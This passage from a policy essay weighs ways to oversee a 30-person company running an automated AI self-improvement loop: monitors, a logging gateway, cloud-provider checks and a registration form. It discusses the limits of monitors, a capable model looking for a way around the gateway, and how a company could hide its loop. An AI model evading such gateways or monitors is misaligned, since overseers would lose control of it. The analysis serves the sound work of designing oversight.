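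At the 30-person company, weekly retraining would produce 52 successors a year. If reviewers spent two working days on each, the reviews would take nearly half of one person's working year. The monitors could cost more, since Ginns and colleagues think only a model of similar ability could check everything. If checking an action took as much compute as producing it, the first monitor alone would double the cost of running the research agents.

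Ginns and colleagues tried the design on five hypothetical incidents based on behaviour seen in real experiments, and found that it would stop three before they took effect. This was a test on paper, so it can't show how a capable model would behave if it looked for a way around the gateway. The log, with a copy outside the company, would give inspectors good evidence of what passed through the gateway but no evidence of a second loop that the company ran elsewhere.

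Cloud providers could help find that second loop. Chan, Winter and colleagues propose more oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, and procedures for pausing particular jobs in an emergency. Governments could also require providers to identify customers who rent large numbers of chips and ask whether they are running a self-improvement loop. This would start to solve the circular problem Kwon and Casper describe, because the provider already knows the customer exists.

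The provider could see how many chips the company rented and how busy they were, but a self-improvement loop might look much like ordinary training. Finding out more could require inspecting private code and data. Many other customers rent 500 chips, so a low reporting limit would produce a lot of paperwork. If the limit were higher, the company could stay under it by dividing its work among several providers. It could also buy its own chips or rent them abroad. A provider with a large contract would also have little reason to ask difficult questions.

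The least burdensome way to oversee the 30-person company is probably to combine a short registration form with checks by cloud providers. The company would declare its loop, report how long each turn took and how much improvement it produced, and get outside approval only for changing its tests or releasing a new model from isolation. Officials could compare the form with the provider's record of rented chips. A company that lied on the form could still pass off its loop as ordinary training, but it would take a legal risk that it doesn't face today, and any employee who knew about the loop could report it.
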